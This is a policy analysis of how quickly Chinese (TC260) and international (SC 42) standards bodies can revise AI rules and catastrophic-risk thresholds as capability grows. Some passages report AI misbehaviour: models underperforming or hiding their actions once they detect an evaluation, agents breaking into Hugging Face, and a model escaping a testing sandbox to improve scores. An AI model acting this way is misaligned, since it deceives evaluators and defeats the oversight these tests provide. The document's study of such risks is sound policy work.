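OpenAI's two designations give a more concrete deadline. A committee that began revising a rule on cyber capability when OpenAI first declared "High" would have had 208 days before the first "Critical" model. A document produced as quickly as TC260-003 could have been ready if the drafters already had a text, but GB/T 45654 would still have been under revision. SC 42's fastest route to a new International Standard takes 252 days even with a finished text, which would have been too slow. A Publicly Available Specification needs a single eight-week vote, so it might have been published in time, but only if another organisation had already written it.

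### Which part of a line goes out of date

A catastrophic-risk line includes a description of the danger and a way to tell whether a model has reached it, and these go out of date at very different speeds.

| How the line is written | Example | What makes it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| By outcome | The model gives a non-specialist substantial help in making a biological weapon | A new kind of danger, or a change in what counts as substantial help |
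| By task | The model completes, half the time, attacks that take an expert 16 hours | A change in the set of tasks, or models that can do all of them |
| By score | The model gets 80 percent on a named question bank | New models that all pass, or questions that leak into training data |
| By computing power | Developers used more than a stated amount of computing to train the model | Cheaper ways to reach the same ability |

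A catastrophic-risk line defined by outcomes could last for ten years, because it doesn't depend on the current generation of models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes a definition of catastrophe that includes at least billions of dollars of damage. According to the paper, this is consistent with both the most severe tier in China's natural disaster relief plan and California's Senate Bill 53. SC 42's members could reasonably take three years to agree on such a definition, provided they didn't also try to agree on a test score.

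But a risk line defined by outcome can drift too. "Substantial help" means help beyond what a person could get otherwise. If evaluators compare each new model with people who already use last year's model, each gain may look small even when the total is large. A committee can avoid this by fixing the comparison, for instance to a person with a textbook and a search engine.

Tests go out of date much faster, as AISI's cyber suite shows. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, 45 times the 16-minute time horizon AISI gives for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With horizons doubling every 4.7 months, models would have needed more than two years to reach 12 hours. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview was solving all six of the suite's tasks of over eight hours on every attempt. Other models may have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 when it was released, but the suite still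 ran out of hard tasks far sooner than the trend implied.

AISI can still compare models only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A regulator who based a legal threshold on the capped results would underestimate what an attacker with more money could get from the same model.

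Models may also distort test results if they detect that they are being tested. Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework cites industry reports of models that lowered their performance or hid what they had done once they detected an evaluation, and concludes that this creates new problems for the validity of safety tests. Dangerous models could then score below an unchanged threshold, even if it carried a recent date.

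### A fixed text with a changing test

For content, GB/T 45654 already keeps the list of risks and the pass rate fixed while the test material is updated weekly or monthly. In CSET's translation, the question bank for generated content needs at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The standard sets the question bank's size, coverage and update schedule but doesn't include the questions themselves.

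Both update intervals are in an appendix of reference methods, so they are technically suggestions. The requirements themselves list a continuously updated question bank only as an example of a measure a provider may take. For a catastrophic-risk line, the standard would need to require both the update interval and a new test after each important change to the model. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack that no model had completed before. The product's name hadn't changed, so tests required only for new releases might have missed the improvement.

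Tests of content are also much easier to update monthly than tests of dangerous capabilities. An employee can write fifty questions about regional discrimination in a day. A realistic company network to attack, or a trial of whether beginners can follow laboratory instructions, may take months to set up. METR released its original data in March 2025 and the expanded suite ten months later, although the 73 tasks it added came from an existing collection. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build longer ones. METR took ten months even though it needs no ballot to change its suite, which suggests that a committee with no procedure at all would struggle to update such a test every month.

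A new test can also unintentionally change which models cross the line. When METR changed its test suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, though the models had not changed. A rule prohibiting release above 180 minutes would have allowed GPT-5 under the old suite and blocked it under the new one.

One option is to run both suites on the same models before switching and adjust the threshold to match. This is feasible, since METR's appendix reports re-estimates for 14 models on the new suite. But someone would need the authority to approve the adjustment, and if approval requires a full revision of the standard, the design loses its advantage.

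TC260 could avoid this by splitting the rule as it already does for data erasure. A national standard would contain the outcome and the duty, while a practice guide would contain the test and the adjusted threshold. This would give the secretariat a lot of power, because a small change to a guide could determine which models companies may release.

SC 42 would find this harder but not impossible. It could ask for a maintenance agency to update the test, as long as it arranged this before publication. It could also leave the test to an outside body and cite it without a date, so that each new version would apply automatically. National institutes such as AISI have the staff to run a test, but SC 42's members would have to agree to follow tests that another country's government controls. China and the United States both vote in SC 42, and it's hard to imagine either accepting the other's institute.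 A workable compromise might be a standard that describes what a valid test must do and lets each country choose who runs it. This would keep the text current, but thresholds would differ between countries.

Neither body should publish the actual test questions, because developers could train on them, either deliberately or by collecting them from the web. GB/T 45654 avoids this by leaving the questions to each provider, but that creates a conflict of interest. An independent evaluator with a private question bank would solve both problems, as long as developers gave it access to their models.

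### Whether state direction solves the problem

The strongest argument for TC260 is that one authority can start a revision when it sees a danger and finish it without asking for anybody's agreement. In SC 42, a little over a quarter of the votes can stop a draft. For the Chinese process to keep a catastrophic-risk line current, however, five things have to be true:

1. An authority that wants a revision can start it quickly.
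2. It can finish the revision without a member blocking it.
3. It will choose to use this power on catastrophic risk.
4. It will have good enough evidence to know where the line should be.
5. Companies will have to follow the new text soon after it comes out.

There is good evidence that China's process can start quickly. SAC approved the CAC's project for a mandatory standard on agents in less than three months, and TC260's secretariat can begin a practice guide without SAC. The phrase "one authority" simplifies somewhat, since the CAC, SAC and the ministry behind CESI are all involved. They seem to cooperate well on AI, but a dispute between them could take as long to settle as one between countries.

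TC260 can also finish quickly when it issues the text itself, as it did with its ethics guide. National standards still need a vote of the full committee, and GB/T 45654 took most of a year even though the regulator was waiting for it. So the claim that nobody can block a revision is nearly true for guides and technical documents, but only partly true for national standards.

The same concentration of power means that if the CAC isn't interested in a subject, few others can move it forward. In SC 42, any national body can ask for an amendment, and a simple majority can start one. So SC 42, though slower, might be the first to address a danger that Chinese regulators considered unimportant.

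#### Political priorities

Chinese officials have to divide their attention between catastrophic AI risks and many others. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks in a September 2026 article, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises. He put political security first, citing fake videos and rumours spread by hostile forces, followed by cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. Neither biological weapons nor loss of control was a separate item. Chen also admitted that laws and governance often lag behind AI in practice, which casts doubt on the idea that state direction is enough to keep up.

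Framework 3.0 has a similarly broad scope. OhmyNews contrasts it with the debate in the US Congress, which concentrates on how powerful a model is. The framework covers the dangers of powerful models too, but adds threats to national ideology, loss of cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. It also classes foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk inherent in AI. TC260 has to update all of this every September, which leaves it less time for a single threshold on weapons.

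However, loss of control has become a higher priority in China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces its rise from a single scenario in 2024 to a governing principle in 2025. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI should always remain under human control. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India.

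TC260 responded to that danger quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Framework 3.0, which TC260 published about two months later, on 14 September, describes models that escaped isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. It doesn't name the company, but the description fits the Hugging Face break-in. SC 42 has no comparably fast response to an incident.

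So far TC260 has used that speed to describe catastrophic risks, not to set thresholds for them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* points out that by late 2025 TC260's framework had already called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risk. In version 3.0 TC260 still only promises to study such guidelines. Geopolitechs thinks the CAC has become more careful about binding rules since it regulated generative AI and now keeps its influence through the yearly framework. If so, the authorities can move fast but would rather not commit themselves to a catastrophic-risk line.

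Political priorities therefore weaken the case for state direction more for some risks than for others. Chinese officials would probably give regular attention to a line on agents or cyberattacks, but they might not do the same for one on biological weapons, at least until they see those weapons as an urgent threat to China.

#### Evidence from evaluators

A committee can't sensibly update a catastrophic-risk line unless someone has tested the newest models. Testing takes access, money and people with unusual skills, which a regulator can't produce by commissioning a standard.

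China has some of this expertise close to the committee. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose director chairs Working Group 9, has helped develop its own warning lines for frontier models. Chinese developers also publish many of their models for download, so outsiders can test them without permission. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments and envisage outside bodies and researchers auditing open models. Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this. Without such monitors, officials may learn about a dangerous ability only after a company has released the model or started using it internally.

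Some of the best evidence about Chinese models comes from abroad. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at the British AISI. TC260 could use that result, but it depends on a foreign government to keep testing Chinese models and publish what it finds. TC260 knows even less about closed US models, which Chen considers a serious risk to China's infrastructure.

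Google DeepMind's safety framework is a useful comparison, because a company can revise its own rules without a ballot and knows its own models well. The framework is built around stated levels of dangerous capability, so it is much closer to a set of catastrophic-risk lines than anything from TC260. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, lists versions in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, which are about nine, seven and seven months apart. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) present the September 2025 version as expanding both the risks it covers and how DeepMind assesses them.

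At a four-month doubling time, capability grows three- to fivefold in seven to nine months. So even when a single decision-maker has the best access to evidence, capability advances quite a lot between versions. TC260's yearly cycle is slower, but not ten times slower. The newsletter also criticises DeepMind for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability, and a state-directed committee has a similar weakness.

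#### Laws that cite an old edition

A revised standard changes nothing for a company if the law, licence or contract it works under still refers to the previous edition. In CSET's translation, GB/T 45654 follows the usual rule for standards that cite each other, under which a dated reference covers only that edition and an undated one covers the latest edition with all its amendments. Its one required reference, on security terms, is undated.

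A regulator who wanted to keep a line current could do the same. The CAC's labelling rules for connected products go further by also accepting technical documents. The drawback is that the committee can then change what the law requires without asking lawmakers. Chinese regulators seem comfortable with this because they direct the committee. A parliament might be less willing to let SC 42 rewrite a prohibition, and would have good reason to cite a fixed edition.

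SC 42 has the larger problem here. A country that adopts an international standard adopts a particular edition, and must act again when the standard is revised. Certificates and contracts may take even longer to update. In China the main delay is the transition period, usually six months. If capability doubles every four months, it almost triples in that time.

### A checklist for revision lag

The table lists questions to ask about any body that promises to keep a catastrophic-risk line current. The answers assume the body has published such a line, which neither TC260 nor SC 42 has done.

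| Question | TC260 | SC 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to notice that models have changed? | Nobody in particular; the CAC and the drafters follow events, and the framework comes out yearly by custom | Nobody; it depends on a member or liaison organisation raising the matter |
| Who can start a revision? | For a guide, the secretariat; for a recommended standard, TC260 with SAC's approval; for a mandatory one, a central government department | The committee, by simple majority for most amendments |
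| How short can the procedure be? | A guide took 32 days from draft to publication in one case; a recommended standard needs at least 90 days of notice and comment, plus the work | One eight-week vote for an amendment to a technical specification, or 12 weeks for an International Standard, plus editing |
| How long do comparable texts take? | 141 days for TC260-003 and 337 for GB/T 45654, both from public draft | Close to three years for the amendment on generative AI terms |
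| Can the test change while the text stays the same? | Yes, through a practice guide | Only with a maintenance agency or an outside test |
| Who supplies evidence about new models? | Developers, Chinese laboratories and foreign institutes, with no guaranteed access to unreleased models | Whatever experts and national bodies bring |
| Who can stop or delay it? | The CAC or the secretariat for a guide; SAC or a committee vote for a recommended standard | More than a quarter of the votes on a draft standard; two members can delay a committee draft |
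| When does a review happen if nobody asks? | Within five years for a national standard | Within five years for a first edition, then up to 12 |
| Do companies have to use the newest version? | Yes, if the regulator cites it without a date, usually after a transition of six months or a year | Only after each country, customer or certifier updates its own reference |

The delays at each stage add up, so a short vote helps little if nobody has to look for new evidence. TC260 took two months to describe the Hugging Face attack and 141 days for TC260-003, a total of nearly seven months. If capability doubled every four months, it would roughly triple in that time. That growth is tolerable if the test leaves some margin and the regulator applies the new guide at once.

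An SC 42 amendment that took as long as the one on generative AI terms would arrive after several-hundred-fold growth. Any test score in it would be useless by then, but a risk line defined as helping a non-specialist build a weapon could still be accurate. Companies could still follow that line if national evaluators had kept their own tests up to date.

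## What short review costs, and what long review costs

Review lets people outside the drafting group catch factual errors, undefined terms and untestable requirements before companies have to follow a standard. Reviewers can also speak up for people the drafters overlooked. A catastrophic-risk line needs all of this. If the drafters leave "substantial help" vague, a developer can argue that its model gives less than that. If they choose a poor test, a dangerous model can pass.

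TC260 and SAC published four versions of China's generative AI requirements in eighteen months: the draft and final technical document, then the draft and final national standard. Comparing them can show what extra review time achieves.

### How long outsiders have to comment

TC260 usually gives outsiders about two weeks to comment on an AI guide. It allowed 13 days for two guides on AI in healthcare and education (Lexis China, *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, 2026). It allowed 14 days for a guide on how AI agents interact (Digital Policy Alert, *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*, 2026) and for the first draft of TC260-003 (Digital Policy Alert, *TC260 draft Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

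| Text | Comment period | Length | Who can comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-005, AI ethics guide | 17 to 26 April 2026 | 9 days | Anyone |
| Guides on AI in healthcare and education | 11 to 24 June 2026 | 13 days | Anyone |
| TC260-003, generative AI | 11 to 25 October 2023 | 14 days | Anyone |
| Guide on AI agent interaction | 29 July to 12 August 2026 | 14 days | Anyone |
| GB/T 45654, generative AI | 23 May to 22 July 2024 | 60 days | Anyone |
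| SC 42 technical specification | Committee draft, then final vote | 16 to 24 weeks | National bodies and liaison organisations |
| SC 42 International Standard | Committee draft, then enquiry vote | 20 to 28 weeks | National bodies and liaison organisations |

The SC 42 figures are based on one committee draft and exclude the gaps between ballots. Individual experts also have less time than the figures suggest, because national mirror committees need part of each review period to collect views and agree on a position.

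A two-week comment period is especially short for anyone who doesn't read Chinese. CSET's English translation of the October 2023 draft is dated 8 November, two weeks after comments closed. Even the 60-day comment period for the GB/T 45654 draft in 2024 was not long enough, since CSET's translation is dated 5 December, more than four months after comments closed.

Consultations also overlap. The whole comment period for the guide on agent interaction fell within the 60-day comment period for the draft standard on grading AI applications, so a small research group might have had to choose which one to comment on.

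Hospitals and patients can lose out when the healthcare guide gets a short review. Under the draft, doctors must review any diagnosis or treatment plan that an AI system suggests, and patients may refuse AI-assisted care. Hospitals would have to build this into their daily work, but thirteen days is hardly enough for a hospital to consult its own departments, and a patients' group might not hear about the draft in time.

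TC260 could extend its comment period from 14 days to 60 with fairly little downside. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow by about 30 percent in the extra 46 days, which a reasonable safety margin could absorb. Matching SC 42's 20 weeks would add 126 days, during which capability would roughly double.

### What changed across the four Chinese versions

TC260 corrected some serious mistakes in its first draft between October 2023 and February 2024, even though the comment period lasted only two weeks. Under that draft, generated content "shall not contain erroneous content", which no language model can guarantee. The final text only required providers to take technical measures to reduce errors. The draft would also have made providers limit how often and how long children could talk to a model each day, while the final text left such limits to guardians. These changes may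 have come from outside comments or from the drafters themselves.

Another change was less clearly an improvement. The October draft required a provider to reassess its model after an important update and file it again with the authorities. The February version required only the in-house assessment, which saved companies work but made regulators less likely to learn that a model had become more capable.

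The October draft of TC260-003 did not include the warning about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make weapons. TC260 added it to the final text after the shortest review, then left it out of the draft national standard in May 2024, before the 60-day comment period began. Outsiders may therefore never have had a formal chance to defend it.

The short review also let through a rule that companies soon challenged. Under TC260-003, a provider that built its service on another company's foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) had to use one filed with the authorities. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) reports that Chinese AI companies and experts questioned this restriction. TC260 left it out of the May 2024 draft of the national standard, which in Geopolitechs' reading allowed providers to build on foreign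 open models such as Llama 3. But TC260 made this correction only in the slower document. The rule remained in TC260-003, which authorities could presumably use until the national standard took effect in November 2025.

The table compares TC260-003 with the two versions of the national standard, using CSET's translations.

| Subject | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft standard, May 2024 | GB/T 45654, April 2025 |
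|---|---|---|---|
| Terms with their own definition | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 90 percent pass rate for generated content | Required | In a reference appendix | Required |
| Other companies' foundation models | Only those on file with the authorities | No restriction | No restriction |
| Users who enter illegal content | Suspend after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and announces the number | Same as the draft |
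| Deception, self-replication and weapons | Warning | None | None |
| Supply chain for chips and software | Must assess | Must assess | No clause |
| Backdoors in the model | No clause | Monitor inputs for backdoor attacks | Inspect the model regularly and deal with any found |
| Models that run on phones and other devices | No clause | No clause | Separate section |
| Languages in the test questions | Not specified | Not specified | Every language the service supports |
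| Time for workers who label data | Must be adequate | Must be adequate | No clause |
| Labelling rules for all 31 risks | Required | Required | Recommended |
| Records of users' consent to training on their input | Required | Required | Recommended |

The biggest gain in the final eleven months was in testing. The May 2024 draft had a four-page appendix of key points for assessors. In the final standard, the appendix runs to 25 pages in translation and gives a method, an expected result and a pass-or-fail rule for each requirement. For example, all three versions require providers to let users turn off training on their input in no more than about four clicks. Only the final version includes a test in which an assessor turns the option off and checks that collection stops.

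The extra time may also have brought in an interest that the earlier drafters had missed. TC260-003 lists 35 drafting organisations and GB/T 45654 lists 41, and neither list includes a foreign company. The phone maker Oppo and the computer maker Lenovo appear only on the later list, and only the later text has a section on models that run on a user's own device. Experts from the two companies may well have pointed out that the earlier text lacked one.

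But the final standard still has faults that a careful reader can find. Its main text only recommends keeping records of users' consent, yet a provider that uses their data without those records fails under the appendix. This looks like an oversight, at least in the English version, because the appendix marks the tests for three other recommendations as optional.

An older fault is that all four versions require a provider to combine Chinese and foreign training data "reasonably" without defining the word. The 2025 appendix, which followed eleven more months of work, includes a test for this, but it only requires the assessor to check whether the proportion is reasonable.

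Many of the new tests also check paperwork. For example, to assess protection against backdoors, an assessor looks for a technical plan and records of inspections, but doesn't have to search the model. A company can complete this paperwork for a model and replace the model a month later. CSET finds that the final version has much more detail on good practice, such as procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. But it also has doubts about compliance with the stricter measures in this version.

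The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of review. According to Geopolitechs, work on the national standard began in June 2023, four months before TC260 published its first draft of the technical document. A working group discussed the draft standard on 11 May 2024, and the drafters used feedback received by 14 May to make their last changes before the public consultation. By April 2025 companies had also been using TC260-003 for more than a year, and they may have found its weak points by applying it rather than by having more time to read a draft.

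### The dispute over a standard for AI agents

Mistakes are more serious in a mandatory standard, because nobody may sell a product that fails to meet it. Some stakeholders therefore objected to the CAC proposing a standard on AI agents while "intelligent agent" still had no settled definition.

As SESEC describes it, the standard would apply to agent applications, on a device or in the cloud, that can call system or local tools to carry out operations for a user. On a broad reading, this covers a voice assistant that only sets alarms. Its maker might then need to provide an emergency shutdown, activity logs and human intervention for high-risk operations, which would be excessive for such a simple product. If the scope is read narrowly, a company could avoid the rules by presenting its agent as an ordinary program with a chat window.

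More review would help with this problem. The drafters could try each definition on a few dozen real products and see which ones it covers by mistake. SAC's June 2026 notice leaves some room for this, since it tells the drafters of all 29 projects to consult widely and ensure quality. But it also tells them to keep strictly to their schedules, which allow 18 months for the agent standard. The notice names China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre as drafters of that standard, and more organisations will probably join.

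Waiting for everyone to agree on a definition is also risky, because companies already use agents, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that some can do serious damage. The meaning of "agent" may also keep shifting as products change, in which case no amount of review would settle it. The drafters could make the duties depend more on what a system can do, such as spending money or deleting files without approval, and less on whether it counts as an agent.

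Chinese authorities are also trying out less binding texts. Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports the publication of GB/Z 185-2026, eight guiding technical documents on how agents connect, covering how they identify and describe themselves, find each other and call tools. CESI, one of the three drafters of the mandatory standard, led the work with more than 30 other organisations. If companies find the terms in these documents unworkable, CESI can apply that experience to the mandatory standard before it takes effect.

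### When waiting improves a standard

Economists have studied whether delay in standards committees serves a purpose. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models a committee whose members back rival proposals. Only a proposal's backer knows how good it is. The members can't pay each other to give way, and no useful compromise is available, so the committee waits until one side gives up, which economists call a war of attrition.

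Delay tends to screen out weaker proposals, because the backer of a strong one usually has more reason to hold out. But everyone has to do without a standard in the meantime. Farrell and Simcoe find that choosing a proposal at random straight away can be better or worse than waiting. Farrell's earlier paper, *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (1996), shows that this war of attrition can be too slow.

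Suppose a committee has two proposed tests for a dangerous AI capability, one worth 100 points and the other 60. Picking at random would give 80 points on average. If the better test always wins eventually but loses 2 points for each month of delay, waiting is worthwhile only if the dispute ends within ten months. If it loses 5 points a month because models are improving quickly, the limit is four months. Screening is therefore worth less for a test score than for a definition of catastrophe, which loses value slowly.

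A neutral party can do better than either waiting or choosing at random, even if it doesn't know which proposal is best. Members with weak proposals tend to give up early. If two proposals are still competing after some time, both are probably good, and the neutral party can pick either one to avoid further delay.

Farrell and Simcoe also consider reducing what each member gains if its proposal wins. This shortens the delay and can give members more reason to improve their proposals beforehand. An AI committee could do this by specifying what a valid test must measure instead of adopting one company's test, so no developer would gain an advantage from having its own method chosen.

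The history of internet standards fits this account. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards the internet runs on, became slower between 1993 and 2003, as the internet was quickly becoming a business and companies had more to win or lose from each decision. AI companies have at least as much at stake today, so a committee that asks them to agree on a restrictive line should expect long disputes.

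The model may also overstate the benefits of delay for safety standards. It describes compatibility standards, where members disagree about which standard to adopt but generally want one. A developer that expects a catastrophic-risk line to stop its next release may prefer no standard. Its willingness to hold out then depends mainly on how much it would lose under the line, not on the quality of any proposal.

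#### How neutral the CAC is

The CAC can break a deadlock, but unlike the neutral party in the model, it has a stake in which proposal wins. It regulates the companies concerned and has political aims of its own, such as controlling what AI systems say about the Communist Party. A committee that expects the CAC to settle its disputes has a reason to write proposals the CAC will like, and members with a different view may not bother to propose anything.

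*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) distinguishes following a leader from negotiating in a consensus body. The two routes differ in how long they take and in how they affect later competition and innovation. TC260 combines them, because its members negotiate the text but know which agency will use it.

The CAC knows more about the technology than the uninformed party in the model, and it has its own reasons to prevent a major cyberattack or the escape of a dangerous agent. On those subjects, it might decide both faster and better than companies would by compromise. Its aims are more likely to lead to a bad decision where they differ from the public's interests, for instance over a line that would also restrict AI systems used by the state. A quick decision would then settle the matter in the state's favour before critics had time to organise.

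SC 42's chair must not favour any country and so is fairly neutral, but lacks the power to choose between two thresholds. TC260 answers to a powerful authority that has its own interests.

### What long review costs

Long negotiation can weaken a text, because it gives companies more time to argue against duties they dislike. During the final eleven months of work on GB/T 45654, the drafters turned two requirements into recommendations and removed both the clause on chips and software and the duty to give data labellers adequate time. The 41 drafting organisations include many of the companies that would have to pay for that extra time, but none that represents data labellers as such. The drafters may still have had good reasons to remove the duty, since "adequate" time is hard to test.

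However, TC260 had already dropped the rules that companies probably disliked most. It removed the restriction on foundation models and the fixed numbers for suspending users within three months of publishing TC260-003. A short process doesn't protect a strict rule from lobbying if the committee is willing to listen.

Long processes also favour organisations that can fund long involvement. SC 42's guidance on generative AI risk will probably take 32 months from the start of the project, and an expert who wants to influence it has to follow the drafts, meetings and comments throughout. A large company can make this part of somebody's job, but a university researcher may run out of funding before the final vote. Short comment periods favour large companies too, because they have staff who can respond within two weeks. Smaller groups would benefit most from early notice of a draft and help with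 the cost of taking part, which a longer process doesn't provide by itself.

Delay does the most visible harm when a law depends on a standard that isn't ready. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Many of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following European standards. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, did not finish those standards in time, and the EU postponed the duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

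The first of these dates is 16 months later than the original. If capability doubles every four months, it grows sixteenfold in that time. The postponed duties mostly concern harms such as unfair decisions, where rules go out of date more slowly. Delaying a catastrophic-risk law by 16 months until its standard was ready would leave several generations of models without a binding line.

China, by contrast, issued its Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, more than seven months before TC260 finished TC260-003. The lack of a standard did not delay the regulation, but companies at first had to comply without detailed instructions.

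### Whether longer review has produced better AI standards

There appears to be no good evidence that longer review has produced better AI standards. Farrell and Simcoe show how delay could select better proposals, but their model is general and doesn't measure the quality of any AI standard. SC 42's two main risk standards have not yet gone through a revision that would show how many mistakes their long reviews missed.

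GB/T 45654 offers some support for longer review, since the final text is clearer and easier to test than the May 2024 draft. But it is only one example, and the drafters' experience with TC260-003, which they had used for more than a year, may also explain the improvement. Nobody seems to have measured whether services that meet the new standard produce less harmful content than those that met the old one. The support is weaker still for catastrophic risk, because the longer process produced a text with less on the subject than the shorter one did.

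TC260 and SC 42 could help settle the question with the comment tables they already compile. If they published the date of each comment and the change it led to, researchers could count how many important corrections arrived after the first two weeks. A high number would be a good reason for TC260 to give its guides a longer review.
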